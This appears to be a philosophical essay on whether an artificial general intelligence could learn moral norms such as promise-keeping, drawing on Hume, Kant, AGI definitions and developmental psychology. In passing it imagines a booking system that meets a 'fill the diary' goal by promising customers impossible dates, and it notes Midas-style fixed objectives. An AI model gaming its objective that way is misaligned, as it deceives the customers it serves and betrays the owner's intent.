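# Can an artificial general intelligence learn human moral norms, and does moral competence depend on intelligence or emotion?

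## The two questions and the terms they use

Machine ethics is the field in philosophy and computer science that studies whether artificial systems can make moral decisions and how people might build systems that make them well. One argument in the field starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform any cognitive task a human can, at human level or better. Such a system could, for example, learn bookkeeping from a manual and a card game by watching two players. People learn most of their moral rules by living among other people. According to the argument, an AGI could therefore learn those rules too and apply them to unclear cases, and it would need no emotions to do so because moral competence depends on intelligence. Philosophers were already disputing this last claim in the eighteenth century.

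### A promise in a repair shop

Suppose Ruth starts work at a small bicycle repair shop. In her first week the owner promises a customer that a bike will be ready on Friday, then closes early on Friday because his daughter has broken her wrist. He phones the customer, apologises, and comes in on Sunday to finish the job. Nobody in the shop thinks worse of him. A month later a mechanic misses a promised date because he went to a football match, and his colleagues are short with him for some days. No one tells Ruth a rule about this. But by spring, when she has promised to cover a colleague's Saturday shift, she knows that she may drop it to drive an injured neighbour to hospital but not to go to a concert. She also knows that even if she is helping the neighbour, she has to ring her colleague and offer to make it up.

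Children start learning about promises early. Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) found that three- and five-year-olds protested when a partner promised to share stickers and then kept them. Children of these ages also kept at a cleaning task longer after promising to continue than after only being reminded to. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment by Leon Li and Michael Tomasello in which 64 children aged three and five watched puppets promise to fetch a toy but return without it. The children thought breaking the promise was wrong whatever the puppet said, but they were more lenient if it had stopped to help a friend with homework than if it had wanted to watch television. *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise* (Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello, 2021) reports a less clear result for the younger group. In the second of its two studies, with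 65 children, five-year-olds judged someone who broke a promise in order to help another person more favorably than someone who broke it to play, while three-year-olds tended to do the opposite. The three-year-olds could already offer reasons, but children seem to learn later which reasons other people will accept, which is most of what Ruth had to learn.

The newcomer could instead be an AI system that handles the shop's bookings and messages and makes promises to customers in the shop's name. It would have to recognize that "I'll have it done by Friday" is a promise and "I'll see what I can do" is not. It would also need some sense that promises differ in weight and that breaking one leaves something owed. The system would then have to generalize from a broken wrist and a football match to new cases, such as a flooded workshop or a friend's leaving party. A camera in the shop would not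 be enough, because the obligation isn't visible. Two shops could have the same bikes and tools and differ only in what somebody said on Tuesday. The entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the puzzle that people seem to create these obligations simply by choosing to.

Philosophers disagree about why breaking a promise is wrong, and the disagreement affects what a newcomer has to learn. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, sets out two families of view. In one, breaking a promise violates the rules of a social practice that benefits everybody, while in the other it directly wrongs the person who was counting on the promise. If the first is right, a system that worked out the shop's rules by watching its people would have what it needs, but if the second is right, it must also grasp what the missed Friday meant to the customer.

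### Why one answer does not settle the other

The argument about AGI conflates two questions. The first is whether an AGI could acquire moral norms from social experience, as Ruth did. The second is whether intelligence or emotion makes someone good at morality.

Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. If a machine without feelings learned when promises may be broken, this would show that feelings are unnecessary only if nothing inside the machine served the function of a feeling, and only if the machine learned what Ruth learned rather than merely coming to give the same replies. Even then, it would tell us little about how people learn morality, just as a calculator's ability to multiply seven by eight doesn't show that a child didn't learn the tables by heart.

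Nor would knowing whether people's moral competence depends on intelligence or emotion settle whether an AGI could learn moral norms. If it depends entirely on intelligence, an AGI could still fail to learn the norms because it lacked the right experience, such as Ruth's experience of working with colleagues who would have been short with her. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from the written traces of human practices without taking part in those practices as people do. If people's moral competence depends on emotion, an artificial system might still learn the norms another way. The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares this to translation: a system could turn "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" into "Where are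 the snows of yesteryear?", and see why "previous years" would be flat-footed, without feeling nostalgia.

The two questions are easily confused in the debate about artificial moral advisers, AI systems meant to help people think through moral problems. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the hope that emotionally detached advisers would be more consistent and impartial than human ones. It also reports the criticism that no fixed set of principles is adequate, because moral values shift with culture and experience. This criticism is about learning rather than emotion, so an adviser without emotions would avoid it by continuing to learn from the people around it. That would not test whether its lack of emotion made it more consistent and impartial.

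### Norms, performance, competence and motivation

A moral norm is a rule about how to treat others that people in a community hold each other to and criticise one another for breaking. "Don't let a customer down for a football match" is one in Ruth's shop. A convention is a social rule that people think an authority could change. The shop's owner can make it fine to wear jeans from Monday, but he couldn't in the same way make it fine to lie to customers about their bikes. Children seem to grasp something close to this difference. Railton cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will resist an authority's rule when they think it harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason. Promising involves both conventions and moral norms. A cycling club can decide that a raised hand commits you to Sunday's ride, but it can't decide that leaving people waiting in the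 rain doesn't wrong them.

Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, by any process. A booking system that sends the same polite apology after every missed date performs well. Moral competence is producing such outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. A competent system would apologise because the customer was relying on the Friday date, and would not apologise to a customer who had cancelled on Thursday. Moral motivation is being moved to act by one's moral judgement. Ruth is moved in this way when she gets out of bed on Saturday because she said she would, though she could have judged that she ought to go and still stayed in bed.

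Writers do not all use "competence" in this way. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. The polite template would meet that definition as worded, though their complaint that existing tests rely too heavily on prepackaged scenarios suggests that they want more. Freire and colleagues describe a strong sense of the term, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and they deny that current language models are competent in that sense. Although the strong sense may well capture what we admire in a good person, it makes concern part of the definition, so nobody needs to investigate whether competence depends on anything like emotion. The middle definition does not settle that question in advance.

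Experiments show the gap between performance and competence, a distinction that Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) credit to Haas and colleagues' work on testing competence. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, they put nine leading models into three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma that had two defensible answers. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant had to decide whether to stop a leak when its instructions were to wait. They then reworded each scenario without changing any morally relevant fact. The rewording changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points, so moral considerations alone can't explain the decisions. Libert and colleagues note that stable choices are necessary but not sufficient for competence, since an employee who broke every promise for fun could be perfectly stable.

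Tests of moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which features of a situation matter morally, gave a more encouraging result. Across the eight models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), irrelevant noise changed how many features a model listed but had much less effect on their moral content. Both findings can be true, because a system might reliably notice that the customer is relying on Friday and still decide erratically what to do about it.

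### Feeling, and knowing what others feel

Affect is the family of evaluative states that includes emotions, moods and feelings of like and dislike. It covers anger, but also the faint unease that makes Ruth reread a message before she sends it. Railton stresses that psychologists mean more by the word than aroused emotion. On his account, affect combines many streams of information and evaluation, then redirects attention, memory and readiness to act all at once. A felt emotion is one that is consciously experienced, such as the guilt Ruth feels when she remembers, too late, a shift she had promised to cover. If affect is described by what it does, something that feels nothing might have it, so the claim that morality needs affect doesn't by itself imply that morality needs felt emotion.

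What a system writes about itself is poor evidence of whether it feels anything. A language model can easily produce "I feel terrible about your bike". Freire and colleagues argue that such fluent reports do not show that the system experiences anything, and that one can reject consciousness in current models without ruling it out for every artificial system.

There are also two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels, as when Ruth infers from a customer's clipped email that he needed the bike for a race. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when his disappointment makes her feel disappointed too. Railton holds that an artificial system could simulate other people's states without reliving them, provided that it models those states well and gives other people's goals intrinsic weight in its decisions. The second condition is important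 because a swindler may model his victim's states very well without giving the victim's goals any such weight.

He also gives governments, companies and universities as existing examples of agents that follow norms but have no feelings of their own. They make commitments and police their own compliance. The example is of limited help, because a company keeps its promises through employees, who can feel ashamed.

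### Two senses of intelligence

The meaning of "moral competence rests on intelligence" depends on how we define intelligence. In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at reaching any given goal. If a business owner tells a booking system to fill the diary, and the system finds that promising impossible dates fills it fastest, the system is intelligent in this sense. In the wide sense, intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth having, so an intelligent system would consider whether a full diary is worth angering customers. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, uses the narrow sense.

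In the wide sense of intelligence, which includes good judgement about ends, the claim that morality rests on intelligence is hard to deny but tells us little. In the narrow sense the claim is bold, and its defenders have to show how skill at reaching goals could give an agent a reason to care about the customer. An argument that switches between the two senses will look stronger than it is. Railton's conception falls between them. He treats general intelligence as a capacity for open-ended problem-solving, and suggests that in humans this capacity depends heavily on building and sustaining cooperation. He also thinks that capable agents would be more dangerous if they could not question their goals on grounds of harm.

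### Hume, Smith and Kant

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement or moral truth depends on emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), David Hume thought that reason alone could neither move us in the way morality does nor tell us what is right. In his account, we approve of a character because we come to feel other people's pleasures and pains, through what he called sympathy. We then correct for our fondness for those close to us, so that our judgements can agree with other people's. Reasoning establishes the facts first, but the judgement itself comes from sentiment. Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean imagining oneself in another's place and finding that one's own feelings there match theirs. His standard was what an impartial spectator would go along with. Such a spectator would share the customer's resentment about the football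 match, but not for long after hearing about the wrist.

Moral rationalism is the view that moral judgement or moral truth depends on reason, and Immanuel Kant is its best-known defender. In one of his examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay, knowing that he can't. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in need should do the same. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, so the man's plan works only if other people don't adopt it. The contradiction lies in what he wills, and any being that can reason could find it, which is why an AGI without feelings can seem well suited to learning morality. The test is much less help in deciding when Ruth may break a promise that she made sincerely. Rationalists disagree about whether moral reasoning motivates. If it resembles the discovery of facts, an emotionless being could learn the truth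 and remain unmoved by it. Many rationalists hold that its conclusions do motivate if it is reasoning about what to do.

Both views combine a psychological claim about how people make moral judgements with a claim about what makes those judgements true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats these claims as logically independent. On the psychological claim, *Sentimentalism naturalized* argues that emotional responses play a key role in everyday moral judgement, but that philosophers' sentimentalist theories are too complicated to describe what ordinary people do. On truth, Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, presents human reactions as what is fundamental about ethics, with no need for a moral law that binds all rational creatures. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, instead describes a view on which our sentiments, like our capacity to feel heat, detect something objective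 whose nature we can then investigate.

Neither possibility by itself rules out the artificial newcomer learning moral norms. If sentiments are detectors, people may need them, but a machine might use some other instrument, as a thermometer measures heat without feeling it. If wrongness consists in what would rightly anger human beings, moral truth depends on emotion, but a system with no emotions might still learn, as facts about us, what angers us and when that anger is fair. A further sentimentalist claim, that a moral judgement is itself partly made of feeling, would prevent such a system from making moral judgements. On that view, the booking system could correctly report every time that the mechanic did wrong without ever having judged him.

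## Whether doing any human task includes moral judgement

Written out in steps, the argument about AGI runs like this:

1. An AGI can do any cognitive task that a human can do.
2. Learning moral norms and applying them, even in unclear cases, is such a task.
3. Humans learn these norms from social experience.
4. What makes humans good at this task is intelligence and not emotion.
5. So an AGI could learn moral norms.

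The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premises 3 and 4 support premise 2. Premise 3 describes a way of learning that a machine might share, and premise 4 is a reply to the objection that moral judgement requires feeling and so isn't a purely cognitive task.

Premises 1 and 2 come first. The sections on how children and artificial systems learn norms test premise 3, and the section on ambiguous cases returns to the last part of premise 2. Two sections on emotion test premise 4. The sections on whether a society teaches the right norms, and on knowing a norm without acting on it, are about how much the conclusion matters.

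### Whether there could be such a machine

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. In their view, a computer can only run a mathematical model, and nobody can write an adequate model of such a system.

Landgrebe and Smith return to the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), where their main reason is statistical. If a system learns from past cases, its performance on new ones can be guaranteed only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think human life breaks this condition because it is non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many histories need not match what happens along any one of them. They use an example from the economist Ole Peters.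 Suppose a bet multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps betting will win and lose about equally often, so her money changes by a factor of about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round and shrinks towards nothing. Similarly, training the repair shop's system on thousands of ordinary bookings would not guarantee how it performs in the week the workshop floods.

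Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that AGI is out of reach with present mathematics. They claim that AGI is impossible in the same sense as solving the halting problem (no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop), but they offer no comparable proof. Rapaport also argues that an AGI has to get results similar to a brain's but doesn't have to copy one, and that people get their results with very incomplete models of the world.

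In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith concede part of the first reply: they don't claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them, only that nobody will obtain the model. Their thesis is therefore partly a forecast about what people can build, and what people have built is evidence about it. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) predicted that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue outside highly restricted contexts, but by late 2026 language models were holding conversations with the public on almost any subject.

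The essay attributes much of these models' success in tests to leaked questions and tuning, and there is good evidence for some of this. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It had audited 138 of the problems and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that models had seen some of the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test with code kept out of public view, leading models scored roughly 23% at its release, against over 70% for comparable models on the older test. But the newer tasks were also harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, and even a score of 23% is some evidence against their prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training. They also accept that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully. These points weaken the inference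 from "there is no guarantee" to "it cannot be done", though they don't prove that AGI is possible.

If they are right after all, the AGI in the argument will never exist, though a less capable system might still learn what Ruth learned about promises.

### A definition that settles too much

If "any cognitive task" includes learning when a promise may be broken, then a machine that can't learn this isn't an AGI, however good it is at physics, and the conclusion is true by definition. But the shop's owner wants to know about the machine he might buy. If a company sells him one that can do everything except this, he can conclude from the argument only that the company shouldn't have called it an AGI.

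If the definition leaves moral ability out, the conclusion is a claim about real machines, but the definition doesn't support it. A defender would have to show separately that a system good at bookkeeping, physics and card games can also learn moral norms.

Existing definitions of artificial general intelligence mostly leave open whether it must be able to make moral judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects several. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which need not include moral decisions such as whether to ring a colleague about a dropped shift. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months, which it might do by fraud. Meredith Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of the process,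 and exclude physical tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such definitions make choices about what is valuable look technical. Calling something intelligent both describes and praises it, so somebody has to decide which abilities deserve the praise. In particular, they think definitions that use the narrow sense of intelligence encourage developers to build machines that can't question the goals they are given. This criticism doesn't show that any of the definitions is wrong, but it does mean that the truth of premise 2 depends partly on a choice someone made before testing any machine.

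The phrase "a human" is also vague. Rapaport reports a colleague's remark that human-level intelligence is a range and that an AGI only has to fall within it. The range for keeping promises is wide, and includes Ruth but also people who have let down everyone they worked with.

### What counts as doing the task

Suppose the customer whose bike wasn't ready on Friday asks the shop's AI system whether the owner treated him badly. The task might be to give the right answer, which is moral performance. It might be to give that answer because of the broken wrist, the phone call and the Sunday work, which is moral competence. Or it might include acting on such judgements, which takes moral motivation. For example, when two bookings clash, the system would have to keep the promise it judges it ought to keep.

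The argument is strongest if the task is to give right answers. We can compare a machine's verdicts with those of thoughtful people, much as we mark a translation, and a definition of AGI based on results plausibly covers them. The argument is weaker if the reasons for an answer matter. A definition that ignores processes doesn't cover why a system answered as it did, and the models that Libert and colleagues tested could change their decisions when only the wording changed.

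The case for counting moral judgement as a human task is weakest if the task includes acting on the judgement. You can set someone the task of saying what is right, but it is odd to set them the task of caring about it. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines will never have a will, because a will is impossible to model mathematically. This claim is open to the same replies as their claim about intelligence.

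Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a good AGI would need to make moral judgements as well as reach right answers. He doesn't count every morally important decision as a moral judgement. A machine that settled every question by maximising utility might behave well, but he thinks it would be judging only if it could ask whether maximising utility was right. He thinks this ability matters for behaviour because any fixed objective can end in disaster, as it did for King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks objects that people can want terrible things, and that majorities have wanted to keep others subservient because of their race or sex. Russell would discount such preferences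 because they frustrate other people's, but Sparks says they should count for nothing even if everyone shares them. He also rejects training a machine to predict human verdicts, since it would copy the mistakes of one time and place.

He makes a good case against fixed objectives, but it doesn't follow that the machine must do the judging, since it could stop and ask someone. That would work in a repair shop with the owner in the next room, but much less well where the machine has to act at once or where everyone it could ask shares the terrible preference. His argument is about what an AGI would need to be good, and it gives no reason to expect that an AGI will have it, though Sparks says there is no reason to think it impossible.

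### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people seem to expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine pre-registered studies with about 3,900 participants in Britain. In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated either an invented AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom extremely high or very low on either intelligence or morality. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the highly intelligent AI's morality at 3.49 on average and the unintelligent AI's at 2.55. Tom's average also rose, from 4.25 when he was described as unintelligent to 4.85 when he was described as highly intelligent. So people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral, but still less moral than the average person.

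Participants may have taken "intelligent" to include good sense. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals. The researchers asked how well the agent knew moral norms, foresaw good and bad outcomes and could justify its actions. They call this moral competence, but a system could have all these abilities without any of them affecting its decisions. They also asked whether the agent was concerned to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. Participants expected an AI that was better at achieving its goals to be more morally competent and, to a lesser extent, to care more about others.

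In the last study, however, participants expected a jump in intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In one pilot study, trust fell slightly after such a jump, from 3.82 to 3.64.

These ratings are of imaginary systems described briefly, so they are evidence about people, not about machines. Myers and Everett do cite findings that more capable current models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. If that is correct, people who trust a clever chatbot may be roughly right about today's products, but their trust could be misplaced if a developer skipped that training. The ratings also suggest that many people will find an argument from intelligence to morality plausible before they have examined its premises.

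### Being able to learn and learning

Margaret Boden, in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, thinks that an AGI could learn to be "moral" (her quotation marks) much as an infant or a dog learns to behave, or an older child learns to be considerate. She presumes that people's praise and blame could affect its decisions. A dog may learn only to avoid being scolded, while a considerate child notices that you are cold and fetches a blanket, and Boden doesn't say how far an AGI would get. She also doubts whether we could make sense of an AGI having motives that mattered to it. She allows that people who reject the whole idea of a machine as a member of the moral community may be right, but thinks that no uncontroversial philosophical argument supports them.

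Even if Boden is right, being able to learn something doesn't mean that one will. Ruth could learn Finnish, but she won't learn it by working in the repair shop for years. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, similarly argue that a machine wholly designed in advance would never pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation. They think success would take a considerable period of social learning in context. They support this partly with mathematics, describing a sequence of problems whose solutions can be learned even though there is no effective way to design them.

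Premise 1 has the same gap, because "can do any task" might mean "can do it now" or "could do it after suitable training". If an AGI can already apply moral norms, it has acquired them somehow, and we would want to know how. If it could apply them only after training, somebody has to provide that training. A firm might train its booking system only on full diaries and never show it what happens to a customer whose bike isn't ready for his race. Even if the system were capable of learning about promises, its training would have given it no examples to learn from.

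## How children learn moral norms

According to Premise 3, humans learn moral norms from social experience. This is clearly true to some extent, since Ruth wasn't born knowing which excuses her colleagues would accept. But children might learn nearly everything about moral norms from experience, or experience might only fill in the details of something they already have. The difference matters for the argument about AGI because engineers could give a machine much of a child's experience, but they can't give it a child's evolutionary history.

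Railton, who thinks that general intelligence and sensitivity to ethical concerns have a common source, suggests that children learn moral norms mostly from experience. He thinks they start with ordinary faculties such as perception and memory, a large capacity for learning, curiosity, and a readiness to trust and cooperate. He doesn't think adults teach them the rest, since adults in many societies give children little direct instruction. He presents this account as speculation, but parts of it are detailed enough to check.

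### Predicting people

An infant depends on other people for almost everything, so she needs to know what they will do next. Railton borrows the "Good Regulator Theorem" from control theory, according to which regulating a system in the best way requires a model of it. An infant who wants milk is, in a small way, trying to regulate her parents. She forms expectations about their behaviour and revises those that fail. A model of their movements alone would predict badly, because a father walking towards the kitchen may be going to get the bottle or his phone. Including his goal in the model improves the prediction, so the need to predict pushes the infant towards representing goals, and later beliefs.

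Railton cites evidence that by nine months infants can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and that by twelve to sixteen months they can relate means to goals. Later they learn that other people may have different desires from their own, then different beliefs, and eventually that people may hold false beliefs or hide what they feel. Moral judgement draws on all of these abilities. For example, a child has to tell a deliberate push from an accidental one to know whom to blame.

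The evidence on whether toddlers keep track of what others know or believe is mixed. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tracked where people looked while they waited for someone to act. The 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether that person knew something relevant. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from goals. Toddlers may not yet keep track of what others know, or the task may have failed to bring it out. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge people by their intentions, even when a well-meant act fails because the person is wrong about where a toy is.

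Railton could accept that children develop this ability later, since his account requires only that they learn it. But the later they learn it, the more a two-year-old's sense of blame must depend on goals alone.

### Trusting first

An infant can't check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to begin by trusting them. Railton thinks she has to begin by trusting other people too. If she relied on nobody until she had proof, she would miss the experiences that could show her whom to rely on. So she trusts by default and becomes more selective as some people let her down. Railton compares this to cooperating on the first turn of a repeated game, with no guarantee from the other player, and cites game theory research on how players who start this way and then reciprocate can compete with opportunists.

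If children are cooperative by default, they should help people they have no reason to please. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested this with 24 infants aged 18 months and a man they had just met. In one of ten tasks, he dropped a marker and reached for it but couldn't get it. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a control version in which the man had no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each infant did all ten tasks, five with a problem and five without.

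In six of the tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and in 84% of cases they acted within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything. He never rewarded or praised them. Helping once is an easy standard to meet, and four tasks showed no difference, but infants this young evidently can recognise a stranger's goal and will sometimes make an effort to help with it. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports the same kind of helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at varying rates. The variation suggests that experience shapes the disposition to help, but it doesn't show where that disposition came from.

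Helping cannot be enough for learning moral norms, because chimpanzees help too. The three chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment helped only when a human was reaching for something. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as human infants did. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds reports of chimpanzees unlocking doors for one another and handing over tools.

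Children and chimpanzees differ more clearly in how they share. The 2006 experiment didn't test sharing, although Railton cites it for his claim that toddlers who have finished a task with a new partner will share what they gain from it. *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, 2011) tested sharing with a device that released three marbles to one child and one to another. Sometimes the two children had to pull a rope together to get the marbles, and sometimes each pulled a separate rope. In the last of the experiments with children, 24 pairs of three-year-olds played a single round. They knew there would be no other, so the child with three marbles didn't need to share to keep the partner cooperating. That child evened the split in 75% of the rounds after joint work and 25% after separate work. Chimpanzees in a comparable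 set-up made food available to their partners no more often after working together than after a windfall.

The result was less consistent for two-year-olds, who shared more after joint work in one experiment but not in another. Even at three, fairness may depend on whether the partner is present. In one experiment in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, children divided nine stickers between themselves and a puppet that had gone away. An even split would have been 4.5, but they kept an average of 5.4 if they had tidied up with the puppet and 5.7 if they had not. The comparison is imperfect because this experiment used a puppet and stickers rather than a classmate and marbles that had just rolled to the wrong end of a box. But these children may have learned that partners object to unequal shares without yet holding themselves to the norm.

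### Someone else's point of view

Foraging animals seem to build two kinds of map, one of where things are relative to the animal and one of where things are relative to each other. Railton thinks children map their social world in both ways too. "Dad gets cross when I grab" is useful to a child, but "Dad gets cross with whoever grabs" also lets her predict what will happen when her brother grabs. She can learn which adults are reliable by watching how they treat each other, before she has dealt with them herself. Because other people's wants differ from hers, she also has to represent their wants separately from her own, or she will keep misjudging what they want.

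Railton argues that the need to predict accurately leads children to grasp how much things matter to other people, which ethics requires. He cites evidence that children who understand minds better later get along better with their peers, and that three-year-olds will step in when one person wrongs another.

Since a swindler can also predict people well, Railton's account also needs the default cooperativeness, which gives the child some inclination to help the people she understands. He admits that social learning has a downside, since children start to favour familiar people and members of their own group as they come to understand social relations better.

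Resistance to authority would be the clearest sign that children do more than absorb what adults want. *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments* (Smetana, Rote and colleagues, 2012), one of the two works Railton cites for it, examines what 70 American children from middle-income families thought about imaginary misdeeds. The study bears on whether children think an order could make a wrong act right, but it doesn't show that children in a range of cultures defy real orders.

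### Hitting and pyjamas

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children distinguish moral norms from conventions from an early age. To test this, a researcher describes two acts to a child, such as hitting a classmate and coming to nursery in pyjamas. The child will probably say that both are wrong. The researcher then asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if it happened at a different nursery. The researcher also asks whether people could change the rule and how much punishment each act deserves. A child who thinks that hitting would still be wrong with the teacher's permission, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine, is treating the rule against hitting as moral and the rule against pyjamas as a convention.

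Smetana and colleagues asked children such questions three times over a year, beginning when the children were between two and a half and four. In the first round, the children already distinguished moral from conventional misdeeds on every measure except punishment, and on that measure only the older children did. Over the year, the children became more certain that moral misdeeds are wrong whatever an authority says.

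So children probably don't learn every rule from adults' disapproval, since adults object to both hitting and wearing pyjamas to school. *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, by Burr and Keeling, suggests that peers' emotional reactions can serve as an easy, approximate guide to which actions are acceptable. A child who used only that guide would avoid trouble, but she would have no reason to think that the teacher could allow pyjamas and not hitting. She needs more information, and the most obvious source is the victim. Hitting makes somebody cry whether or not the teacher has a rule about it, and most children know from experience how being hit feels.

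Psychologists and philosophers have since doubted how sharply the test separates moral rules from conventional ones. It works best with plain cases of harm or etiquette. In other cases, its measures can give conflicting results. Punching a man hurts him, but a boxing referee can make it acceptable by starting the round. Spitting on a stranger's grave injures nobody, but many people would think it wrong in any country. When an act counts as moral by one measure and conventional by another, researchers have to decide which measure matters.

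The data from Smetana and colleagues hint at the same problem. Children with more self-control were better at seeing that moral rules hold in other places, but slower to develop the idea that people can't alter those rules. This may mean only that some questions are harder than others, or it may mean that children acquire several ideas at different times and adults later group them all as "moral". The test still provides useful evidence that young children don't treat all rules alike. James Blair later used it to study psychopathy (see the section on emotion in moral judgement).

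### How wide is the rule?

A child who knows that a rule is moral may still not know how far it extends. Adults rarely state a rule in full. They say "Don't do that!" and leave her to work out what "that" was. Shaun Nichols and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference. The learner starts with some confidence in each of several candidate rules, then shifts it towards those that best predict what she sees.

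Suppose a girl at nursery is trying to work out the rule about other children's towers. It might be a narrow rule, "don't wreck a tower", which forbids four things: knocking the tower over, pulling out a brick, throwing something at it and sitting on it. Or it might be a broader rule, "don't wreck a tower or let one get wrecked", which forbids those four things and four more, such as watching a baby crawl into the tower or seeing it wobble without steadying it. The girl then sees an adult tell off three children, one for knocking a tower over, one for pulling out a brick and one for sitting on a tower.

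All three cases break both rules, but they still favour the narrow one. If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the chance of any particular one is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad rule. The chance of these three in a row is then (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the broad rule, so the three scoldings are eight times as likely if the narrow rule is right. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally probable, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Intuitively, if adults also objected to letting towers fall, it would be a bit of a coincidence that nobody had got into trouble for it yet.

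The calculation explains how a child could learn the limits of a rule when nobody states them and nobody tells her which acts are allowed. It also makes several assumptions:

- The scoldings are a fair sample of the violations. Adults probably notice a child who sits on a castle much more readily than one who fails to steady it. If they only ever commented on active wrecking, the three cases would be equally likely under either rule, and the girl should stay at even odds.
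- The three cases are independent. If one adult with a particular dislike of castle-sitting produced all of them, they shouldn't count as three.
- Adults don't make mistakes. One scolding for letting a tower fall would rule out the narrow rule completely, whereas a sensible child would allow for the adult having been unfair.
- The girl has only these two rules in mind, and she can already tell wrecking something from letting it fall.

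The last assumption matters most for premise 3. Bayesian inference describes how to choose between candidate rules, but something else has to provide them.

### Starting with some of it built in

Moral nativists think that children are born with some of the structure they need to learn moral norms. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people have an innate moral grammar. He models his argument on one from linguistics, known as the poverty of the stimulus. Young children receive little explicit instruction in their language and hear only a finite number of sentences, but they come to understand and produce any number of new ones. Some linguists saw no other way to explain this and concluded that children must have an innate grammar. Similarly, three-year-olds can tell that a deliberate shove is worse than an accidental one, though hardly anyone explains to them why.

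Adults also make moral judgements they can't explain. About 80% of the students in Railton's ethics lectures say that one should divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. About 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this would also kill one person and save five. Researchers have found the same pattern in different cultures, and no explanation of it is widely accepted. A nativist can attribute these shared judgements to an innate structure that we all have.

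Burr and Keeling work with a milder view, in which our moral concepts develop around innate tendencies to evaluate certain things, such as a tendency to dislike unfairness. Natural selection could have favoured this tendency because it helps animals gain from cooperating, and other primates also react badly to unfair treatment. Hamann and colleagues similarly suggest that our ancestors came to share the rewards of joint work because nobody would keep choosing a greedy partner. They say their results support this at least indirectly.

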